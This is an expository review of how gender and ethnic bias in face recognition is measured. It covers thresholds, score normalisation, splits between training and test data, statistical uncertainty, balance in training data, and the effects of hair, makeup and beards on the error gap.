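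An international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10 (2024), now covers how to measure and report differences between demographic groups in biometric systems. For two groups, such as women and men, it sets out a difference and a ratio. For more than two, it gives the Gini coefficient and the largest error rate relative to the geometric mean. The Gini coefficient suits Linghu and colleagues, who mainly compare four ethnic groups, but the ratio is easier to read for gender alone. The standard's use of the Gini coefficient is not an independent endorsement, because two of the researchers behind GARBE, Howard and Sirotin, co-edited it, as Biometric Update's *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved* reports. ISO/IEC already lists the standard as "to be revised".

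### One threshold or one for each gender

The FPD of 0.5 in the earlier example assumes a global threshold. If the tester instead sets separate thresholds for women and men, each chosen so that exactly 1 impostor pair in 10,000 passes, women's FMR falls from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, matching men's. The FPD therefore falls to 0, even though the network, embeddings and similarity scores haven't changed.

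The change in threshold can be small. If impostor scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.07, raising the women's threshold by 0.02 would be enough to remove the threefold difference in false matches. Any genuine pairs of women with scores between the old and new thresholds would then be rejected, so some of the gap in false matches would become a gap in false non-matches. If the system has only one threshold, the threefold difference remains.

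*DenseFace*, by Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues (2026), gives a real example for race rather than gender. The researchers tested a strong open-source model on four ethnic groups, with a separate threshold for each group set to a false match rate of one in 1,000. The model accepted between 99.4% and 99.8% of genuine pairs in every group. When the researchers applied the threshold for white faces to everyone, the false match rate was 4.8 times as high for Asian faces as for white faces, 5.4 times as high for Indian faces and 6.7 times as high for African faces. The true match rates, measured at separate thresholds, did not reveal these differences.

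Many papers on reducing bias nevertheless use separate thresholds, largely because of the test sets they share. One popular set, Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), has 3,000 genuine and 3,000 impostor pairs for each of four ethnic groups. Its protocol sets a separate threshold for each group to maximize that group's accuracy. Papers report the average accuracy and its standard deviation across the groups, and new papers must do the same to be comparable with older ones. Linghu and colleagues include these figures for comparison but "strongly discourage" their use in future work, arguing that giving each group its best threshold makes a system look fairer than it would be in use.

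Kotwal and Marcel distinguish differences in score distributions from differences in the errors that follow once someone sets a threshold. This distinction provides a better argument than habit for separate thresholds. A researcher who has changed a network's training may want to know how well it separates one woman from another, whatever the threshold, and accuracy at the best threshold for women gives a rough answer. That accuracy depends on how much the group's genuine and impostor scores overlap, and it stays the same if both sets of scores shift together. It therefore can't show that a system with one threshold treats the groups equally.

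### Very low false match rates

The threshold that gives the best accuracy on RFW is also far more lenient than the ones real systems use. In Linghu and colleagues' tests, a 50-layer ArcFace model reached an average accuracy of 95.43%. If its errors split evenly between false matches and false non-matches, it accepted about 460 in 10,000 impostor pairs (photos of two different people), whereas a real system might allow one. Results at the stricter threshold depend only on the few most similar impostor pairs, and a method can improve typical scores without improving the scores of those pairs.

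The two kinds of test can therefore rank the same models differently. When Linghu and colleagues doubled the ArcFace model's depth to 100 layers, the standard deviation of accuracy across ethnic groups fell from 0.93 to 0.67, suggesting a fairer model, but the FPD rose from 0.64 to 0.88, suggesting a less fair one. MixFairFace, a method that mixes the features of different faces during training, had the smallest spread in accuracy of the ten 50-layer models they compared, but a higher FPD than ordinary ArcFace.

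The ranking of methods by overall performance can also depend on the test. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, an easy and widely used test, MixFairFace and ArcFace both reached 99.67% accuracy. On a harder set, at an FMR of one in 100,000, MixFairFace recognised 73.4% of genuine pairs and ArcFace recognised 90.9%.

Strict thresholds create another problem by leaving few errors to count. The FPD values that Linghu and colleagues report for RFW move in steps of about 0.06, which is what the formula gives if only about 11 impostor pairs, in all four groups together, crossed the threshold. The rise from 0.64 to 0.88 could then reflect a handful of pairs. The direction of the change is more believable than its size, because the deeper ArcFace model also had the higher FPD on two other test sets, including one where the researchers compared every image with every other.

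The same difficulty affects the gender example. With 10,000 independent impostor pairs for each gender, a tester would expect one false match for men and three for women. The men's count would equal or exceed the women's by chance in more than a fifth of such tests. A test ten times as large would make that very unlikely. The ISO/IEC standard has clauses on uncertainty and sample size, which matter most for these measures.

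### Correcting finished scores

A system's operator can also reduce the gap without retraining the network, by giving groups different thresholds or by score normalisation, which adjusts finished scores as Geradts did. In *Post-comparison mitigation of demographic bias in face recognition using fair score normalization*, Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020) describe a version that needs no gender labels. They sort embeddings into 100 clusters of similar faces and find the threshold that gives each cluster an FMR of one in 1,000. The system then corrects every score:

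$$\hat{s}_{ij}=s_{ij}-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(t_i-t)+(t_j-t)\big]$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the original score of faces $i$ and $j$, $t_i$ and $t_j$ are the thresholds of their clusters, and $t$ is the global threshold. Suppose the global threshold is 0.35 and two faces come from a crowded cluster with a threshold of 0.40. Their score of 0.38 becomes 0.33, so the system now rejects the pair.

Terhörst and colleagues tried this with two older networks, FaceNet and VGGFace, on three sets of photographs. The table gives the FNMR within each gender at an FMR of one in 1,000.

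| Photographs and network | Men before | Men after | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morph, FaceNet | 0.6% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Morph, VGGFace | 4.6% | 3.6% | 12.2% | 10.6% |
| ColorFeret, FaceNet | 16.4% | 14.2% | 21.7% | 18.9% |
| ColorFeret, VGGFace | 22.5% | 24.2% | 27.3% | 27.0% |
| Adience, FaceNet | 51.3% | 26.0% | 38.4% | 28.2% |
| Adience, VGGFace | 46.4% | 44.6% | 47.0% | 49.9% |

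In four of the six cases, results improved for both genders. With VGGFace on ColorFeret, the gap narrowed mostly because men's results got worse, and with VGGFace on Adience, it grew from 0.7 to 5.2 points. The paper's headline figure, an 82.7% reduction in gender bias, comes from FaceNet on Adience. That figure is based on the standard deviation of the two genders' error rates, which does not show that men had the higher rate before the correction and women had it afterwards.

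Bultygov and colleagues correct scores according to how crowded the space around each embedding is, which they estimate from its 128 nearest neighbours in a reference set of 54,000 people. With the strong model described above, the correction cut the false match rate for African faces from 6.7 to 1.7 times the rate for white faces and left true match rates almost unchanged. The result depends heavily on the number of neighbours. In tests with two other models, using 10 neighbours reduced the false match rates of other racial groups to a few hundredths of the white rate, while using 1,024 left them at about three to five times the white rate. Women's embeddings also tended to lie in more crowded regions than white men's, so the method might help women, but Bultygov and colleagues report false match rates only by race.

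Such corrections are appealing because they act directly on the errors people experience, take little effort, and work on a network that someone else trained. However, separate thresholds for women and men require a recorded or predicted gender label for each person. That label may be wrong, and some people fit neither category. These thresholds also deliberately treat people differently by gender. Normalisation by clusters or crowding needs no gender labels but can overcorrect. Neither approach changes the embeddings.

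## What training, validation and test data each show about the gap

Training-time methods try to improve the embeddings themselves, and whether they seem to work depends heavily on which images researchers use to check them. Engineers normally adjust the network's weights on a training set, compare settings on a validation set, and keep a test set for the final measurement. In face recognition, they must also decide whether the validation and test images show people from the training data (seen identities) or other people (new identities). The same network can have a gender gap of 1 point on one set and 6 points on another.

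### An experiment with celebrity photographs

In a 2021 experiment, Cherepanova and colleagues measured the gap on training, validation and test data. They used CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, which comes from the project *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. Versions of the experiment later became chapters of two doctoral dissertations, Cherepanova's *Adversarial Robustness and Fairness in Deep Learning* (2023) and Nanda's *Foundations of Trustworthy Deep Learning* (2024).

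The training set had more than 185,000 images of 9,177 people, 4,058 men and 5,119 women. For validation, the researchers held back three images of each person in the training set who had more than six. The test set had images of the remaining 1,000 people, 487 men and 513 women. The 2021 paper gives the number of test images as 9,177, probably by mistake, since that is also the number of people in the training set. If the training set had 185,000 of CelebA's photographs, about 17,600 remained for testing, or 17 to 18 per person.

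The two backbones, ResNet-18 and ResNet-152, are standard networks with 18 and 152 layers. Both used CosFace with the same margin of 0.35 for everybody, and focal loss, a variant of the usual loss that gives less weight to images the network already classifies well. The table shows the test results given earlier alongside those for the training and validation images, all without any fairness method.

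| Network | Images | Men's accuracy | Women's accuracy | Gender gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Training | 97.7% | 94.7% | 3.0 points | 2.3 |
| ResNet-18 | Validation | 84.4% | 77.1% | 7.3 points | 1.5 |
| ResNet-18 | Test | 93.2% | 88.6% | 4.6 points | 1.7 |
| ResNet-152 | Training | 99.3% | 98.2% | 1.1 points | 2.6 |
| ResNet-152 | Validation | 89.0% | 82.7% | 6.3 points | 1.6 |
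| ResNet-152 | Test | 94.9% | 90.7% | 4.2 points | 1.8 |

A shortage of women in the data cannot explain these gaps. Women make up 56% of the people in the training data and have more gallery images each, on average, than men. The extra images should make women easier to identify, since a search succeeds if any image of the right person is the closest match.

Both networks have their smallest gender gap on the training images, but also their largest ratio between the two genders' error rates. The gap is largest on the validation images, where the networks make the most errors for both genders. Much of the difference between the training, validation and test gaps therefore reflects how hard each task is.

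### Why the three gaps differ

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Seen | Seen | New |
| Images | Used in training | Held back | New |
| What identifies the person | Classification head | Nearest neighbour | Nearest neighbour |
| People to choose from | 9,177 | Up to 9,177 | 1,000 |

On training images, the head picks one of the 9,177 training people. By the end of training, the weights fit these images so well that nearly all the answers are right, which limits the gap. Men's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the gap cannot be larger than women's error rate. For ResNet-152, that rate is 1.8% on training images, so the training gap cannot exceed 1.8 points, however badly the network performs on women outside the training set.

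Without the head, accuracy was lower on the validation images than on the test images, even though the validation images show people from the training data. This is probably because the gallery for a validation image contains up to 9,176 wrong people, compared with only 999 for a test image. If the validation images served as each other's gallery, each one also had only two correct matches, compared with 16 or 17 for a typical test image.

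A larger test gallery could widen the gap even if the network stayed the same. As a rough calculation, suppose every stranger independently had the same small chance of scoring higher than the right person. Enlarging ResNet-18's gallery from 1,000 to 9,177 people would then cut men's accuracy from 93.2% to about 52% and women's from 88.6% to about 33%, widening the gap from under 5 points to nearly 20. Real errors cluster on poor photographs, so the true effect would be much smaller, but probably in the same direction.

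The ratio of women to men also matters. If a network mostly confuses people with others of the same gender, a woman in the training group could be mistaken for 5,118 people and a man for 4,057. The test set has almost equal numbers of women and men, so part of the larger validation gap may come from the surplus of women. In her dissertation, Cherepanova reports that gender imbalance in the gallery is as important as imbalance in the training data.

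The gap's fall from 7.3 points on validation images to 4.6 on test images therefore doesn't show that the network handles new women better than those it has already seen. To isolate the effect of being in the training data, a test has to use the same gallery for people who were in that data and people who weren't. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of this kind by Dulhanty and Wong, in which rank-1 accuracy was 79.71% for people on the training list and 75.73% for everyone else.

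The test gap is closer to the gap in real use than the training or validation gap is. A fairness method is best judged by comparing its test gap with the baseline's.

### Overfitting to a fairness goal

A network overfits when training improves its results on the training images but not on new ones. Engineers have long known that overfitting affects accuracy, and Cherepanova and colleagues argue that it also affects fairness. Simple models, such as linear ones, cannot memorise their training data, so equality between groups on that data often carries over to new data. Deep networks, however, have enough weights to memorise the whole training set.

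Some fairness methods add a penalty for any difference between women's and men's average loss on the training images. This penalty can lose almost all its effect once the network fits nearly all of those images, because both losses are then close to zero and so is the difference. Among people it was not trained on, the network still makes more errors on women than on men.

A network can also satisfy the penalty in a way that works only for the training images. With a mild penalty, ResNet-18's training gap went from 3.0 to −0.5 points, but its test gap only fell from 4.6 to 4.3. Training accuracy had fallen to about 80%, so there were many training errors for the penalty to act on, yet it made little difference to the gap for new people.

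Another possible explanation is that the equal accuracy depended on the head and was lost when the head was removed. To check this, Cherepanova and colleagues kept the head and used it to classify the validation images. The networks trained with the penalty were still no fairer on these images, so removing the head cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers conclude that the networks overfitted. In experiments on chest X-rays, Nanda found that even the reduction in the penalty itself did not generalise to new images, although training directly targets the penalty.

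Validating on new photographs of the people in the training set can miss a gender gap that appears with new people. When Cherepanova and colleagues gave women a larger margin, ResNet-152's validation gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points, while its test gap rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points. A team that looked only at the validation images would have chosen the network with the larger test gap. Validation therefore needs people who are not in the training set, and the final test needs a third group of people. Imposing the fairness goal on held-back images does not solve the problem, because those images then become training data.

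Veldanda and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-Parameterized Regime*, studied MinDiff, the main training-time fairness method in Google's TensorFlow software. They recommend combining it with techniques that limit overfitting, such as ending training early. Large networks trained this way were fairer than smaller ones. However, they tested the method on sorting images into a few categories, which is much simpler than matching the faces of new people. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, note that the field still lacks a standard way to train deep networks under fairness constraints.

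### How large a change one test can support

A different 1,000 celebrities would have given somewhat different accuracies. If every test image were independent, the standard error of the gap would be:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{n_m}+\frac{p_w(1-p_w)}{n_w}}$$

Here $p_m$ and $p_w$ are the accuracies for men and women, and $n_m$ and $n_w$ are the numbers of images. With ResNet-18's accuracies and about 17,600 images, the standard error is 0.43 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 points.

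Images of the same person are not independent, though, because a celebrity who closely resembles another may be hard to identify in every picture. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the squared standard error by $1+(k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of images per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on that person's images.

| Correlation ρ | 95% margin of error for the gap of 4.6 points |
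|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.8 points |
| 0.1 | ±1.4 points |
| 0.3 | ±2.1 points |
| 1 | ±3.5 points |

The true correlation is unknown, but even in the extreme case, where all of a person's images succeed or fail together, the interval runs from 1.1 to 8.1 points. The baseline gap is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance in which celebrities were in the test.

A bootstrap gives an interval without assuming anything about the correlation. The tester draws 1,000 people at random from the test set, allowing repeats, keeps all the images of each person drawn, and recalculates the gap. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Dai and colleagues used a refined version of this method for error rates at a threshold, and recalculated the threshold in every draw. On a test set of about 10,000 people, one model's FNMR was 1.65% at an FMR of one in 10,000, with an interval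 from 1.5% to 1.9%. At an FMR of one in a million, its FNMR was 19.14%, with a wider interval, from 15.8% to 23.8%.

Two networks tested on the same people share some of this chance error, since a hard photograph tends to be hard for both. If a fairness method changes the outcome for 6% of each gender's images and the correlation is 0.1, the margin of error for the change in the gap is about 1.2 points.

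Training the same design twice produces two different networks, because each starts from random weights and processes its images in random order. Ganesh (2023) found in *On the Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* that measures of fairness between groups vary significantly when only this randomness changes. Dooley and colleagues retrained their best face recognition models with three random seeds, the numbers that determine these random choices, and some designs had very large standard errors.

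Cherepanova and colleagues report one result for each setting, without seeds or intervals, but their other baselines give a rough idea of the spread. ResNet-18 had a test gap of 4.6 points after ordinary training, 4.8 when trained on 90% of the images, and 4.6 with a few extra layers on top. ResNet-152 had a gap of 4.2 points without the extra layers and 4.6 with them. These are not true repeats, and they all use the same test people, but they suggest that the gap varies by perhaps half a point between runs.

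If half a point is the standard deviation between runs, the difference between two single runs has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, or about 1.8 when combined with the 1.2 points from the choice of test people. So a single test can reliably detect a change in the gap only if it is roughly 2 points or more. It can't show that ResNet-152 is fairer than ResNet-18 (4.2 against 4.6 points), or that the mild penalty helped (4.3 against 4.6). The rise from 4.2 to 8.1 points with the larger margin is well beyond chance. Results close to 2 points are less certain, because the researchers tried more than 20 settings and a few could look good by luck.

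Comparing women's and men's false match rates (FMRs) takes many more people. A common rule requires at least ten expected errors, and a stricter one requires 30. The 513 women in the CelebA test set form 131,328 pairs, which would produce about 13 false matches at an FMR of one in 10,000. But each woman appears in 512 of those pairs, so the pairs are not independent. On IJB-C, a standard test set of 3,531 people, Dai and colleagues found that the effective number of independent comparisons at this FMR was only a fifth of the number of possible pairs of people. If the same ratio held for CelebA, the women would supply the equivalent of two or three independent false matches, too few to compare with the men's.

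### People who appear in both training and test sets

Cherepanova and colleagues divided a single collection so that no one appeared in both the training and test data. Many other researchers train on one public dataset and test on another, and the same celebrities often appear in both. In *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) found that 47% of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular test set, were also in MS1MV2, a training set of 5.8 million images. They then trained networks on equally large subsets of MS1MV2 with and without the overlapping people.

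The overlap raised measured accuracy by 0.04 to 1.01 points, with larger increases on harder tests. Dai and colleagues point out that six competing losses trained on MS1MV2 differed by only 0.17 points in average accuracy. A researcher could therefore easily mistake the effect of overlap for that of a better method.

The effect seems to be much larger at strict thresholds. Dai and colleagues tested a network trained on WebFace42M, a collection of face images of about 2 million people, on another public collection, MS1MV3. An audit found that 88.6% of the people in MS1MV3 were probably also in WebFace42M. The researchers removed those people and duplicate entries from the test without changing the network.

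| False match rate | FNMR, all test people | FNMR, overlapping people removed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 times |

Much of the increase in FNMR comes from the higher threshold. Training pushes the people in the training data apart, so very few pairs of them have high impostor scores. Typical impostor scores were almost the same for seen and new people, but the highest scores were higher among new people. To reach an FMR of one in a million, the threshold had to be 0.34 with everybody in the test and 0.53 without the people who were also in the training data. A genuine pair with a score of 0.45 would therefore pass only in the first test. The higher threshold multiplied the FNMR by about 4.1, and lower genuine scores among new people multiplied it by another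 3.4.

Removing the same number of people at random made no difference, so the test set's smaller size is not the cause. The people who remained may still have been harder to recognise for other reasons. The audit flagged a person when one of their images closely resembled a training image, and people with poor photographs are more likely to be missed. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining, but only measured accuracy at a lenient threshold. There is good evidence that overlap between training and test data inflates a network's test results, but the factor of 14 is less certain.

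Dataset makers try to remove overlaps, with mixed success. WebFace42M's makers say they removed people who were also in IJB-C, but Dai and colleagues estimate that about 10% of IJB-C's people are still there. Overlap can also distort comparisons between models. At an FMR of one in a million, a public model had 3.2 times the FNMR of Dai and colleagues' network on the full test, but 1.5 times after the overlapping people were removed.

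People who appear in both the training and test data can shrink or widen the measured gender gap, depending on how many are men and how many are women. As an invented example, suppose a network identifies 95% of men and 91% of women who were not in the training data, and 99% of men and 98% of women who were. The gap for new people is 4 points. If half the men and half the women in the test were also in the training data, the measured gap would be 2.5 points. If half the men but none of the women were, it would be 6 points. A tester can avoid both distortions by removing the overlapping people from the test and reporting how many men and women are left.

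## Why women's faces are matched less accurately, and what balanced training data changes

Networks trained on equal numbers of women and men nearly always still do better on men. The usual explanation for the gender gap is a shortage of women in the training data, which implies that equal numbers should close it. The premises behind this explanation hold up fairly well: training sets contain fewer women than men, and networks are less accurate on kinds of people they saw less often.

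Women are a minority in many public training sets. Albiero and Bowyer report in *Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (2020) that men make up about 73% of the people and 67% of the images in MS1MV2, which many ArcFace models are trained on. VGGFace2, another popular set, is about 60% male. But CelebA has more women than men, and in the 2021 experiment on it, the gaps were still more than 4 points for people who were not in the training data. Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot check how many women it contains.

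### Training sets with different shares of women

In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer trained 42 networks, using seven training sets drawn from VGGFace2 and seven from MS1MV2. For each source, one set was the full dataset and another was a balanced version, made by removing men until both genders had equal numbers of people and images. The other five were smaller and equal in size, with men making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the people. Each of the smaller MS1MV2 sets had about 22,500 people and 1.9 million images.

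The researchers trained a 50-layer ResNet on every set with each of three losses: the ordinary softmax loss, a combined margin loss and the triplet loss. The combined margin loss merges the margins of ArcFace, CosFace and an older loss called SphereFace. The triplet loss has no classification head. It compares three images at a time and trains the network to place two images of one person closer to each other than to an image of somebody else.

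They tested the networks on Caucasian and African-American mugshots, the good-quality Notre Dame photographs, and IJB-B, a collection of celebrity photographs and video frames of very mixed quality. Accuracy here is the share of genuine pairs accepted at a false match rate of one in 100,000. The researchers appear to have set that rate separately for women and men, so the results don't show differences in false matches. The table gives the results for the most accurate combination, MS1MV2 with the combined margin loss.

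| Test images | Accuracy for | 0% men in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian mugshots | Men | 90.9% | 98.6% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| | Women | 97.7% | 97.6% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| | Average | 94.3% | 98.1% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| African-American mugshots | Men | 94.8% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| | Women | 98.4% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% | 97.9% |
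| | Average | 96.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| IJB-B | Men | 35.4% | 38.2% | 51.7% | 43.4% | 38.8% |
| | Women | 19.4% | 24.2% | 27.2% | 23.0% | 20.4% |
| | Average | 27.4% | 31.2% | 39.5% | 33.2% | 29.6% |

All five networks accepted more than 99% of genuine pairs for both genders on the Notre Dame photographs, so there was almost no gap to measure.

Training on too few women lowers accuracy on women's faces. On the Caucasian mugshots, accuracy for women rose from 94.9% to 97.5% as the share of women in the training data went from none to half. Raising the share further made almost no difference. On the African-American mugshots, accuracy for women was higher when men made up a quarter of the people in the training data than when there were no men. All-male training gave the best accuracy for men in 20 of the 24 combinations of loss, training data and test, but all-female training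 gave the best accuracy for women in only six.

When the training data was half men and half women, accuracy was still higher for men, by 1.8 points on the Caucasian mugshots, 1.3 on the African-American mugshots and 24.6 on IJB-B. The gap was smallest on all four test sets when men made up 25% of the training data, but mainly because men's accuracy fell. Narrowing a gap this way is known as levelling down. On the Caucasian mugshots, going from 50% to 25% men lowered men's accuracy by about 0.6 points and raised women's by 0.1. On IJB-B, accuracy fell for both genders, but more for men.

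Each network was trained only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance. But the advantage for men is too consistent to be chance, since men had higher accuracy in 22 of the 24 comparisons using the larger balanced sets. One exception was a tie in which the network accepted only 0.01% of genuine pairs for each gender. Albiero and colleagues suspect that mislabelled images in VGGFace2 caused this failure, because a network trained on a smaller sample from the cleaner MS1MV2, with the same number of people, accepted 41.9% of genuine pairs for men and 20.6% for women on the same test.

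The balanced version of MS1MV2 contains the same women as the full version but only about half of the men's images. With the combined margin loss, training on the balanced version lowered accuracy for both women and men on three of the four test sets. For women, it fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on the Caucasian mugshots and from 25.7% to 22.3% on IJB-B. Albiero and colleagues conclude that, with a good loss and good data, a training set with more men than women gives the best results for everyone. But the full set is much larger than the balanced one, which could explain its advantage. Among training sets of equal size, the best average accuracy came from 50% men on two tests and from 75% men on the other two.

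The weaker losses gave a different result. With softmax, the balanced set produced higher accuracy for both genders in all eight comparisons. With the triplet loss, women's accuracy rose in six of eight, although the paper's conclusion reports a rise in all eight.

Training a separate network for each gender doesn't help much either. With the combined margin loss, one network trained on both genders was more accurate on average than two networks each trained and tested on a single gender. The difference was under 1 point on the controlled photographs and about 2 points on IJB-B.

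### Imbalance in the training set and in the gallery

The 42 networks only compared pairs of images. In identification, the mix of people in the gallery also matters. Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) varied the gallery and training mixes separately in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*. They used CelebA, three network designs, and both CosFace and ArcFace. In the first experiment, every training set had 3,967 people and 70,000 images, and only the share of men changed. The test gallery had 406 men and 406 women who were not in the training data. The table shows rank-1 accuracy with CosFace for MobileFaceNet, a small network, and the much deeper ResNet-152.

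| Men in training | MobileFaceNet, men | MobileFaceNet, women | Gap | ResNet-152, men | ResNet-152, women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.8% | 93.8% | −2.0 | 85.4% | 88.7% | −3.3 |
| 10% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 0.2 | 90.2% | 89.4% | 0.8 |
| 30% | 95.2% | 94.2% | 1.0 | 92.7% | 89.4% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 96.1% | 94.0% | 2.1 | 93.6% | 89.7% | 3.9 |
| 70% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 3.0 | 94.9% | 88.9% | 6.0 |
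| 90% | 96.8% | 92.4% | 4.4 | 95.1% | 87.2% | 7.9 |

The gap nearly closes when men make up about 10% of the training data, but only because accuracy falls for men, with no improvement for women. Reducing the share of men from 50% to 10% cut ResNet-152's gap from 3.9 to 0.8 points. Men lost 3.4 points of accuracy and women lost 0.3.

A model trained on no women matches women's faces much less accurately than one trained on a few. When Cherepanova and colleagues removed the last 10% of women from MobileFaceNet's training data, accuracy on women's faces fell from 92.4% to 88.7%. A shortage of women in the training data can therefore make the gap much larger, though it isn't the only cause.

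In a second experiment, the researchers kept equal numbers of women and men and varied how many images each person had. When men had about 14 images each and women 3.5, ResNet-152's accuracy for women fell to 75.3%, from 88.8% with equal numbers of images. Much of the drop came from a common form of reweighting called class-balanced sampling. It makes each person count equally in training, however many images they have, so the network sees the few images of each woman repeatedly. This did not make up for the missing images, and networks trained without it coped better with the imbalance.

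Adding more women to the gallery makes each woman harder to identify, while adding more images of each woman makes her easier to identify. A ResNet-152 trained on equal numbers of women and men showed both effects. Its accuracy was 3.8 points lower for women than for men when women made up 90% of the people in the gallery, and 1.3 points lower when they made up 10%. With equal numbers of women and men in the gallery, accuracy was 11.2 points lower for women when men had four times as many images, and 1.7 points higher for women when women had four times as many.

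These effects can hide a gap from an auditor. Researchers often split one dataset at random into training and test parts, so both have the same shortage of women. The ResNet-152 trained on 90% men had a gap of 7.9 points with the balanced gallery, but only 2.3 points when the gallery was also 90% men. The second gallery had half as many people, but that explains little of the drop, because when training and gallery both had equal numbers of women and men, the smaller gallery reduced the gap only from 3.9 to 3.4 points.

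Cherepanova and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights. These recognised men more accurately than women in a balanced gallery. They also did better on men when men supplied 80% of the gallery images than on women when women supplied 80%. A shortage of women in training data cannot explain these gaps. A random network still tends to give similar pictures similar embeddings, so the most likely explanation is that two pictures of the same woman differ more than two pictures of the same man, for example in hair or makeup. The network's design could also contribute.

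When people and face recognition networks answered the same set of identification questions, both were less accurate for women. But they often made mistakes on different individuals, so the reasons are probably different.

### Hair, makeup and beards

If the photographs themselves favour men, making women's and men's test images more alike should shrink the gap without any change to the network. Albiero, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021), using mugshots and a separate set of web photographs of Asian celebrities. They used software to label every pixel as face, hair or something else. In the mugshots, the face usually filled 25% to 45% of a woman's image and 45% to 70% of a man's. Women's hair more often covered the ears and the sides of the face, and men's chins reached lower in the picture.

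To equalise the images, the researchers first blacked out everything outside the area where women's faces usually appear. They then paired each woman's image with the man's image whose visible face area overlapped most with hers. This left 4,730 images of each gender for Caucasians, 12,383 for African Americans and 16,573 for Asians. They ran ArcFace, a network trained on equal numbers of women and men, and a commercial product.

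In the matched mugshots, women's false non-match rate (FNMR) was about the same as men's or slightly lower. In the Asian web photographs, women's FNMR moved closer to men's but stayed higher. ArcFace's training data was mostly male in all of these comparisons, so a shortage of women in training cannot be the main reason for women's higher FNMR in the original mugshots.

The researchers then matched the numbers of images with and without makeup. Women's FNMR improved further on the Caucasian mugshots, and the remaining difference in the Asian photographs shrank again. Makeup matters more in web photographs because it is common there. *Mixed-Modality Dual Face-Hair Retrieval* (2026) reports that 65% to 72% of women's images in two large celebrity collections show makeup, compared with under 0.3% of men's.

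Matching the visible face area did not fix false matches, because two different women still tended to get higher similarity scores than two different men. Albiero and Bowyer had offered one possible explanation, that women's faces vary less. They used eigenfaces, an older technique that describes every face as a mixture of standard patterns, and counted the patterns needed to capture 95% of the variation. The count was 187 for Caucasian women and 222 for Caucasian men, and 229 for African-American women and 287 for African-American men. The small Notre Dame set was an exception, with 82 for women and 80 for men.

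Women's faces are smaller on average, and Albiero and colleagues speculated that differences in size and shape make them harder for a network to tell apart. Later experiments in *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* did not support this. They used three-dimensional scans to compare wide with narrow faces, equalise the spread of face heights, and match 464 images of each gender on the ratio of width to height. None of this noticeably changed the difference between women and men. The samples were small and the measurements simple, so subtler differences in shape could still matter.

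Beards are a better candidate explanation for the gap. A bearded man and a clean-shaven man look less alike than two clean-shaven men, so facial hair makes false matches between men rarer. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) reports facial hair in 70% of the mugshots of Caucasian men and 90% of those of African-American men. The second figure is probably too high, because the software used to detect facial hair correctly classified only 32 of 100 clean-shaven African-American men in a check.

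They removed all images with facial hair or bald heads, then paired women's and men's images in which hair covered nearly the same area. The table shows d-prime, which here measures how far apart women's and men's scores are. A value of 0 means the two average scores are the same.

| Network and photographs | Impostor scores, before | Impostor scores, after | Genuine scores, before | Genuine scores, after |
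|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, Caucasian mugshots | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.004 |
| ArcFace, African-American mugshots | 0.509 | 0.129 | 0.283 | 0.003 |
| ArcFace, university photographs | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.228 | 0.000 |
| Balanced training, Caucasian mugshots | 0.287 | 0.113 | 0.260 | 0.028 |
| Balanced training, African-American mugshots | 0.410 | 0.085 | 0.375 | 0.042 |
| Balanced training, university photographs | 0.204 | 0.023 | 0.261 | 0.091 |

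After the matching, the difference between women's and men's impostor scores fell by between a quarter and nine tenths, and the difference in genuine scores almost vanished. The network trained on balanced data did not consistently improve on ArcFace. Before the matching, its gender difference in genuine scores was larger than ArcFace's in all three sets of photographs.

These results are less certain than they look, because the filters left only 684 images of each gender for the Caucasian mugshots and 344 for the university photographs. Bhatta and colleagues warn that some of the genuine-score results may be unreliable. They also compared their results with 1,000 random samples of the same size, and counted a result as evidence against chance if it was more than one standard deviation from the random average. That is a lenient test, since about a third of random results would normally fall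 that far away. ArcFace's genuine-score results were only 1.2 to 2.1 standard deviations away. Its impostor result for African Americans was about 20 away, so hairstyle almost certainly explains a large part of the impostor difference for that group.

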